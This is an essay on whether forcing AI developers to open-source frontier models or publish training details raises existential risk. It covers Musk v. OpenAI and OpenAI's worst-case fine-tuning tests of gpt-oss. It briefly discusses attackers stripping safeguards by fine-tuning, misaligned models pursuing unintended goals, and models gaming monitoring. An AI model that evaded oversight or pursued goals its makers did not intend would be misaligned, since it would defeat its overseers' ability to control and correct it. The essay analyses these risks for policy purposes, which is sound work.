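# Requiring AI Companies to Open-Source Frontier Models or Publish Training Details: Effects on Existential Risk

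## What the two requirements would make public, and how that could raise catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and most keep them on their own computers, so customers can use a model but can't download it, and they learn little about how it was made. Some proposed laws would require developers to release the model for anyone to download and run. Others would require them to publish training details: the data, the architecture, the computing power, the algorithms and the methods used to refine the model after its initial training. Supporters expect such rules to make the world safer. Critics fear they would add to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

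The phrase "open source" blurs the two requirements. It comes from ordinary software, where a programmer who has the source code has more or less everything, but an AI system has more parts. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, counts eight, from the chips to the people who label the data, and argues that lawmakers should decide about each one separately. *The Model Openness Framework*, by White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), lists 17 components that a developer could release, and criticizes most developers for stopping at the architecture and the final weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight. It is fully open-source only if the developer also releases the code and either the training data or enough information about the data to rebuild it.

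### How developers make a model, and what they could publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how developers build these models. They start by collecting enormous amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and, if they choose, dangerous content. In pre-training, the model begins as a network of connections. The strengths of these connections are called weights, and at first they encode nothing useful. Training software gives the model an example, measures the error in its guess, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. The software repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model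 by showing it worked examples, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they build a product around the model, with filters that screen questions and answers.

Reaching the frontier from scratch this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model is far cheaper, because the weights no longer change: a question passes through the network and an answer comes out, with no trillion examples to work through. Whoever receives the weights therefore gets the product of the whole training run and pays only for the computing that each answer takes. At the frontier that bill is not trivial. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing per question. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work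 of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that the largest open-weight models still demand substantial hardware and expertise from anyone who wants to run or fine-tune them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which can add abilities or remove safeguards.)

| What a developer could publish | Kind of disclosure | What a recipient can do with it |
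|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model release | Run the model, study its insides, fine-tune it, pass on copies |
| Architecture and the code that runs the model | Model release or training details | Put the weights to work; without them, see the structure but not what the model has learned |
| Training code | Training details | Repeat the training run, given the data and the chips |
| Training data, or a description of it | Training details | Look for bias, illegal material or dangerous knowledge; train a rival model |
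| Algorithms and post-training methods | Training details | Copy an improvement without paying for the experiments behind it |
| Computing power used | Training details | Estimate the model's cost and rough capability |
| Results of safety tests | Safety disclosure | Check the developer's claims; look for weak spots |
| Safety policies | Safety disclosure | Hold the developer to its promises |
| Incident reports and logs | Safety disclosure | Trace failures to their causes; learn where the system is blind |

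Of the things the two requirements would make public, only the weights give others a working model. Training details give them knowledge, which takes money, chips and time to turn into one. Figures on computing power are probably the least risky of these details. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that regulators use them as a rough proxy for capability, and they would not tell a rival much about how to build a model. Publishing training data lets outsiders find problems in it, but can also expose private medical records. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used open image dataset, which outsiders could hardly have done if the dataset had been secret. Safety disclosure, which covers a model's dangers rather than how to build it, carries a similar but smaller risk. Nobel and colleagues warn that attackers can use public error logs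 to find a system's weaknesses. A law can reduce this risk by letting companies redact sensitive passages. It can also require structured access instead of publication, so that chosen people can use or study a model under set conditions without receiving its weights.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Model weights are files, and a developer has no control over copies that other people have downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find the file on another site or keep it on a private disk.

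For the same reason, the developer of an open-weight model can't fix flaws in copies people have already downloaded. When someone finds a trick that gets past a closed model's safeguards, the company can change the model or its filters, and every customer gets the new version at once. An open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. People who want the flaw will keep the old version, and products still built on that version will have the flaw too.

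The company's filters and usage monitoring do not apply when someone runs the model on their own hardware. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, and attackers can undo them by retraining it on harmful examples. Developers are working on models that resist such tampering. In the most encouraging result in the *International AI Safety Report*, removing harmful examples from the data before training blocked malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities. Developers have to do this before training starts, so it would be too late to use this defence on a model that had already been built when a law forced its release.

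Tse and colleagues note that a developer can openly release a closed model at any time but can never undo the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every step before release more important. A developer can't withdraw a published training method either.

### Four routes to catastrophe

**Deliberate misuse.** A group that wanted to kill very large numbers of people could use a capable model to help it develop a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Releasing the weights of such a model would remove some of those safeguards and let users remove the rest by fine-tuning. One person could make an unsafe version and share it with thousands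 of others who lack the skill to make their own. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because of the hardware required. The hardware requirement offers some protection, but cloud companies rent such hardware out.

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only months, so any one release may add little risk, but small additions can accumulate over successive releases. Defenders also benefit, because they can run and adapt an open-weight model on their own systems to find vulnerabilities. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably varies by field. In biology, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that attackers already have the advantage.

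Publishing training details would enable misuse more slowly than open-sourcing models, because anyone using the details would still have to pay for a training run. The delay would depend on the price of that run. Kembery (July 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of roughly 140 over five years, though the estimate's margin of error allows for a factor from about 25 to about 2,500. Publication would lower the price faster, because everyone would get the leading companies' efficiency gains at once.

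**Loss of control.** If a company discovers that its closed model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, the company can switch it off. If the weights are public, thousands of operators may be running copies, some with the safeguards removed, and nobody has a list of them. A release mandate therefore seems to increase this risk. Tse and colleagues, however, leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does.

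Their point deserves some weight, but less than it first appears. There is bound to be little evidence about an event that has not happened. Z.AI also releases open models itself. And the framework's own list of accident risks describes much of how such an event could happen. Harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and everything built on a popular base model inherits its flaws, including any ability to game monitoring. However, some research into how models work internally and how to align them requires the weights, so release could help people solve the problem while making a failure harder to contain. Publishing training details raises the same worry indirectly, because it would enable more developers to build such systems out of regulators' sight.

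**Faster competition.** A company with a lead of only weeks will find it harder to spend time on testing than one with a year's lead. A duty to publish training details could do the most damage by shortening that lead. Kembery wrote that giving away a frontier model's architecture, weights and training data would be "financial suicide", or at least a huge advantage to competitors. Releasing the weights alone would also help rivals, who could study them and freely use the model for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier. Even so, a close follower may be enough to make the leader hurry.

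An open-source mandate might instead slow progress at the frontier, even as it narrowed the gap between developers, because a company that must give each model away has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on being first. Much depends on whom secrecy holds back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open-weight release, lists whether current access controls constrain the actors of greatest concern as one of the questions that often remain unresolved. Safety disclosure, by contrast, could ease the pressure to race, because a developer that can read its rivals' test results has less reason to assume that they are cutting corners.

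**Concentrated power.** If a single company or government controlled AI systems far more capable than everyone else's, it might entrench itself so firmly that nobody could remove it or correct its mistakes. This is the strongest argument that openness reduces catastrophic risk, since publishing a model's weights ends exclusive control of it. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) says that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications and would profit from that competition.

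Nobel and colleagues doubt that openness disperses power so much. A company can release a model's weights and still keep its computing power, distribution channels, training data and skilled staff. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence. A mandate could forbid such terms and require companies to publish the data too, but it could not redistribute data centres, and whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies of an open model. Publishing training details disperses power even less evenly, because only those who can afford a training run can use them.

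### The case for openness

There are also arguments for openness besides the one about power. Outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and protect their most advanced models, especially those used only internally. With the weights, independent researchers can check a developer's claims, look for flaws its staff missed, and study a model's internals in ways the company's interface does not allow. If they also have the data and logs, investigators can work out why a system failed and who is responsible. Poorer universities and countries can build on models they could never afford to train. Bengio and colleagues accept most of this, and add that more scrutiny makes people more likely to find flaws but does not guarantee it. They also say that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but only for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite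 that judgement but omit the condition, which is important for frontier models.

### Permitting, encouraging and requiring release

A government can permit, encourage or require open release. In July 2026, an open letter from a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026), but this position does not commit signatories to releasing their own best models. Google and OpenAI soon signed, although both offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban, and quotes its argument that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", since thieves can breach them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights.

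Proposals before the US Congress in September 2026 range from encouraging open models to restricting model release. One bill would encourage the adoption of American open-source models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Another measure would require certain AI companies to disclose information, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). A Senate draft would restrict release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Safety rules can also restrict open release unintentionally. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) observes that safety proposals often assume one company controls what happens downstream, which no open-weight developer does. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after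 release that such developers could not have met.

Someone can therefore oppose both a mandate and a ban, and the difference between permitting release and requiring it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A developer that is permitted to release a model can test it, find that it gives real help with a biological weapon, and withhold the weights. Under a mandate with no exception for dangerous models, the developer would have to release them. Few existing laws require anyone to release frontier weights, so most of the evidence comes from models that developers chose to release. A mandate would extend release to the models they chose to withhold, which include most of the strongest, so the record of voluntary releases probably understates the risks of a mandate and may also understate its benefits to research.

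## OpenAI's retreat from openness and the lawsuit over it

OpenAI started out promising to share its research, but within eight years it was publishing almost nothing about how it built its best model. Its founders had discussed in private emails when to stop sharing. Those emails became public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the company, partly for failing to open-source its technology. If he had won, a judge might have ordered OpenAI to publish its work.

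### From open research to a closed GPT-4

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In their announcement, which Fortune (2015) quoted that day, they wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". The certificate of incorporation committed the company to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Both statements are weak commitments, because researchers can ignore encouragement and someone has to decide when open-sourcing is "applicable".

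The founders were franker in private about the limits of openness. In June 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed to Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November, Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

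Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded an email from an unnamed correspondent who warned that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Sutskever, the research director, explained to the others that if AI at some point improved extremely fast (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Until then, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

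OpenAI released its first large language model, GPT-1, with code and weights, as Björkegren recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). It was more careful with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing a smaller, weaker version first and the full model later because, it said, stronger models might do harm, for instance in influence campaigns. Staging a release gives a developer time to see how people misuse the small version before it decides whether to release the large one. If a law set the release date, the stages would still give defenders some warning, but the developer could not withhold the full model.

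OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, write that the model's inner workings stayed secret. But Musk's lawyers acknowledged in his first *Complaint* (2024) that OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the model's design and training data, and that other people used it to create similar models. The lawyers are right about the paper, so GPT-3 is an early example of a developer withholding weights while publishing training details. Those details were enough to help others build similar models without the weights.

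OpenAI stopped publishing those too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the architecture, hardware, training method, data and amount of computing, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. Musk's lawyers thought the real reason was mainly commercial. Björkegren notes that other observers had pointed out that the secrecy coincided with models that made money. Sutskever evidently believed the safety reason, and later predicted that everyone would come to see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". But both motives were reasons for the same policy, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

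### Bostrom's analysis of openness

People who worried about AI safety disagreed about openness from the beginning. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described a split within the field and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), tried to work out the consequences of openness one at a time. He mostly used the term to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, and he did not consider weights separately.

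He first considered speed. Sharing existing code and ideas gets them into use sooner, because any number of people can use an algorithm at once. If one laboratory chooses to share, it probably speeds up new research too, because others can build on its work. A law requiring everyone to share could slow new research, because companies would earn less from their ideas and may spend less on finding them. Some incentives would survive, since copying takes time and the best young researchers like employers who let them publish. Laboratories would also waste less effort duplicating one another's work. Bostrom therefore called the result of openness imposed by regulation ambiguous.

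Faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI. He reasoned that safety researchers already share most of their work, so more openness would speed them up less than it would everyone else. However, he expected the overall effect on the pace of progress to be modest and worried more about competition.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines that a finished system needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but one with rivals close behind would lose its place to a less careful developer if it did. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A close race makes it just as hard to adopt a safety method that slows the system down, as in Bostrom's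 example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

Closer competition makes it less likely that one small group will capture all the benefits, which was a large part of OpenAI's original appeal. Brockman had told *Wired* in 2016, in an answer that Musk approved, that many agents of similar ability might keep a bad actor in check. Bostrom doubted this, partly because AIs built from the same shared code may all have the same flaw. He also argued that if a future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, the chance that somebody uses it grows with the number of people who can make it. A world with many AI powers might be unable to agree on preventing that. He thought even the political effects of closer competition looked negative on balance when judged by existential risk alone.

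He weighed this against the help outsiders could give. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because it quickly becomes obvious when a system can't do its job. Outside researchers would correct some of that optimism, and may care more about safety because they have less to gain from improving the product.

Bostrom's verdict therefore depends on what a developer shares. He considered it "unambiguously good" to share safety techniques, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also spur the race. The main danger comes from sharing source code and science, and it depends on timing. Whatever a laboratory publishes long before advanced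 AI arrives will have spread by then anyway, so early openness adds little danger.

This is close to the plan in Sutskever's email, to be open early and closed later. Bostrom argued that a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly committed itself to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that this commitment was one of the main reasons to favour openness. A credible commitment would require something binding, such as a law or an enforceable contract, and Musk claimed to have a contract.

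### What Musk asked the courts for

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and filed his first suit in a California state court in February 2024. His lawyers described a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would be a non-profit and open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". They argued that the company had broken this agreement by keeping GPT-4's design and training secret for commercial reasons. They asked the court to order OpenAI to continue its "long-standing practice" of making its research and technology available to the public. Bloomberg took this to mean all of OpenAI's research and technology (*Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*).

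OpenAI (2024) replied within a week by publishing Sutskever's email, to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human-like range of abilities). The quotation in the post's main text stops just before the words about recruitment. The email is good evidence that the founders expected to become less open for safety reasons, but poor evidence that they had agreed to do so for profit, which was what Musk accused them of. A few days later, in the *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), OpenAI's lawyers called the Founding Agreement "a fiction". Fortune (2024) reported that they also argued Musk wanted to help xAI catch up.

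Musk sued again in federal court in August 2024. The federal *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Altman sold him the idea of a laboratory that would decentralise its technology "by making it open source". This time his lawyers asked the court to enforce OpenAI's contractual promises in general terms, award damages and rule on Microsoft's licence to the technology, but they did not explicitly ask for publication. Fortune still described the suit that October as an attempt to make OpenAI open-source all the research behind GPT-4. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) attacks OpenAI's turn into a for-profit business and describes a charity founded on "safety and transparency".

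Three weeks before the trial, Musk's lawyers listed five remedies in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026). One was a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to safety-first development, "open research" and the broad benefit of humanity, with the court supervising any future product release that affected those commitments. The others would have removed Altman and Brockman from their posts, recovered their gains and those of investors such as Microsoft, and undone the for-profit conversion, which the lawyers called the most fundamental remedy. The notice did not name any model or weights for OpenAI to publish. Musk's own record on openness was mixed by then. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) had noted his statement that he started xAI to further his commitment to open-source AI, but xAI released Grok 4 as a closed model.

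Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that in closing arguments on 14 May 2026, Musk's lawyer was still accusing OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves while failing to open-source their technology. OpenAI's lawyer answered that no evidence showed any restrictions on Musk's donations. Four days later, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, SiliconANGLE reported in *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

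No court decided whether OpenAI had promised to be open or had broken such a promise. The law academics Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to be limited to a narrow legal point, and think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose. Lawsuits like this are also a weak way to force AI companies to open up, because most of them never promised to.

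### What an order to publish would have meant

If Musk had won and a judge had ordered OpenAI to return to its old practice, the judge would first have had to work out what that practice was. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-1 at once and those of GPT-2 in stages, but for GPT-3 it published a paper and kept the weights. An order modelled on GPT-3 would have required OpenAI to publish GPT-4's training details, which Musk's lawyers complained were missing, while one modelled on GPT-1 would have required releasing its weights irreversibly.

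Safety claims would have been even harder for a court to judge. By Musk's account, OpenAI could withhold things for safety reasons but not for commercial ones, and it had given both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. For each model, a judge would have had to decide which reason was the real one, probably with help from independent experts who could examine the model and its test results. The court would have been doing a regulator's job with the threat of contempt as its main tool. The injunction Musk wanted in 2026 would also have required OpenAI to put safety first and to do open research, duties that conflict when a model is dangerous. Still, an order with a safety exception would have been much less risky than a release mandate without one.

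An appeal court can't recall published weights, so OpenAI would surely have asked to delay any release until its appeals ended. Publishing GPT-4 would have added little risk, because by May 2026 it was three years old and anyone could download a stronger model. The danger was the supervision of future releases, which would have covered OpenAI's newest systems.

The order would also have bound only OpenAI, so Google, Anthropic and xAI could have studied its methods while keeping their own secret. OpenAI was right that the suit would help a competitor, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. By Bostrom's reasoning, the order would have made the race closer. A law that applied to every frontier developer would be fairer, but it would also narrow the gaps between them.

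### Would forced openness keep a few firms from holding decisive power?

The best reason to override a developer's objections is that secrecy could let a few firms grow too powerful for anyone to restrain. Jeremy Howard makes this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against proposals to license frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company will still be able to fine-tune the full model, study and alter its weights, and use it to build a better one, so their lead will grow. Others who want power will then steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend about $100 million training their own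 model. The groups that succeed could become stronger than any state, and the public would have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials, but within a week someone had leaked them publicly, as Björkegren describes.

Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), makes a similar argument about companies' own choices. OpenAI, which had just released the open-weight gpt-oss, and Meta, which was holding back its largest Llama, had both settled on releasing open models behind the frontier and keeping their frontier models closed. He calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which everyone must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". With the weights, auditors could search a model for hidden faults, and businesses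 could adapt it without showing their data to the developer. People had already shared more than 140,000 variants of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Neither Howard nor Brooks asks for a mandate, and the July 2026 industry letter, which raises the same concern about concentration, doesn't either. Howard opposes licensing but would accept a duty to describe how a model was trained. Brooks wants openness by default, with outside testing before release if necessary. Yet their argument seems to support a mandate. If companies choose to keep their best models closed, permitting release won't open them, so anyone who believes that closed models lead to tyranny has a reason to compel release.

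Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the computers needed to run it. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run a million copies of its model, and a university has enough for a hundred. Publishing the weights lets the university run its hundred copies, which may be plenty for research and for checking the laboratory's claims. But the laboratory still runs ten thousand times as many, and if those copies can do AI research, they will help build the next model. According to Musk's first complaint, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive reassured customers that his company could carry on alone: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft's rights to the technology were only one of the assets he listed. OpenAI says it sought billions of dollars a year because it realised in 2017 how much computing it would need.

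Brooks concedes that frontier models take immense capital and that perhaps only a few firms will be able to make them. Howard answers that volunteers could pool their home computers, as they have for scientific projects like Folding@Home. He reckoned in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in gaming than in AI. But home machines exchange data over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre, and AI companies have bought many chips since he wrote. He also fears a society in which "the most valuable commodity, compute, is owned by an elite few", which could happen even if every model's weights were public.

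This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Bostrom thought that a single company was less likely to control most of the world's computing power than to make a decisive discovery in secret. Money can buy chips, many countries have them, and governments can regulate them to some extent. If he was right, power would be less concentrated in a world where hardware determines who leads than in one where a secret algorithm does. Publishing weights also goes further than the sharing he had in mind. The weights already contain the results of the computing and data used to train them, so everyone catches up at once for that one model. People can also escape dependence on a company without matching it. If one firm's model answered most of the world's questions, the firm could shape what people believe, as Howard warns, or cut off its critics. A public copy would let others run a version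 that the firm doesn't control.

A mandate might still not address the most worrying kind of power, because a duty to publish only models on sale would let a company keep its strongest model for its own use and give it more reason to do so. Extending the duty to every model would mean publishing the dangerous ones too. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but some developers were evidently less sure, since they added safeguards against biological misuse that year.

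Auditors can look for concealed faults through structured access, without a public release. Bostrom's preferred kinds of openness, about capabilities, goals and plans, would also let a government see a company pulling ahead while there was still time to act, without giving anyone else a dangerous model. He adds that this openness would make it easier for the government to take over the company, which would concentrate power in the government instead.

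## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model before releasing its weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI voluntarily released the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2 six years earlier. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and measured their capabilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

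Training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but the trained model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes.

### The most dangerous version OpenAI could make

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this missed the main danger, because a determined attacker will alter the model before using it. They considered an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. They used OpenAI's best training methods to reduce refusals to almost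 zero without making the model less capable. They also trained one copy to excel at biology and another at cybersecurity. OpenAI kept these copies private.

The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They also asked whether gpt-oss would be more capable in these fields than models already available to download. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology, so the company's technology could evidently reach that level.

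OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High capability threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps where someone making a weapon would probably get stuck, such as working out why an experiment had failed.

| Biology test | Expert score | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
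|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
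| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The cybersecurity copy performed less well. On professional-level hacking puzzles, it scored three percentage points below o3, by OpenAI's figures, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, each of which they expected a human professional could break into. No model broke into any of them without hints. These results date from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

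OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already public, but would not significantly advance them.

### How much the test proves

If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's capability relative to other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, so those models could probably do better than their scores suggest. Still, gpt-oss did advance the open frontier on TroubleshootingBench, where it clearly beat all three even before fine-tuning. That test is arguably the most informative of the four, because OpenAI built it from protocols that nobody could find online, so a model could not score well by remembering the answers.

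A real attacker might also do better than OpenAI. The researchers admit that they used fairly little training data, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that putting back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more than the training they tried.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The review was narrow because OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights.

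The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not share them, and it had still not published them in October 2025. This is a serious gap because outsiders can check how well gpt-oss did on each test but not what thresholds OpenAI used. A model's score on ProtocolQA seemed especially important to the decision because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests did not.

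### Marginal risk as the difference between two worlds

Imagine two worlds that are identical until the day a developer decides whether to release a model. In one it publishes the weights, and in the other it keeps them. The marginal risk of the release is the chance of catastrophe in the first world minus the chance in the second:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe if released) − P(catastrophe if withheld)

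How much risk a release adds depends on both the model and what else is public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year is 1.2% when only today's weaker open models are available, and 3% once attackers can download a model as capable as a hypothetical Model X. Releasing Model X before any equally capable model is public would add 1.8 percentage points. If such models are already public, releasing it would add only a little, perhaps because it is slightly cheaper to run.

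| Situation (invented numbers) | Yearly risk if withheld | Yearly risk if released | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals of Model X are already public | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.1 points |
| Model X is the strongest model in existence | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 points |

The model is the same in both rows, but its marginal risk is 18 times higher in the second.

When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1. During the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and both were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer stood out. By publishing their weights, the two companies had lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

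The first row of the table can be misleading, though. The risk there is about 3% whatever the developer does, but earlier releases made it that high. Eighteen releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would raise the risk from 1.2% to 3% without any of them looking dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

A mandate aimed at frontier models would mostly apply in the second situation, because few if any public models will match a frontier model when its developer finishes it. gpt-oss was not in that position, since OpenAI had stronger models that it kept closed. A release mandate in force in the summer of 2025 would have covered the model behind ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI was treating as High. OpenAI could also have cancelled the gpt-oss release if the tests had gone badly, which a mandate without an exception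 would not have allowed. The gpt-oss case is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous mandated releases would be, though it is a useful example of how to test a model.

There are two reasonable objections to this. The first is that a mandate would itself raise the baseline, because once every frontier developer must publish, the second company to reach a given level adds little to what is already public. That's true, but the first model with any new dangerous ability would still be released when nobody else had it. The second objection is that open models catch up anyway, so if they would have matched Model X in nine months, the mandate brings the danger forward by nine months rather than creating it. How bad that is depends on what people could have done in those nine months, and on whether open-weight developers would have chosen to publish a model that dangerous.

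### The dispute over how much evidence there is

The main arguments about releasing very capable models predate gpt-oss. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI, but they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

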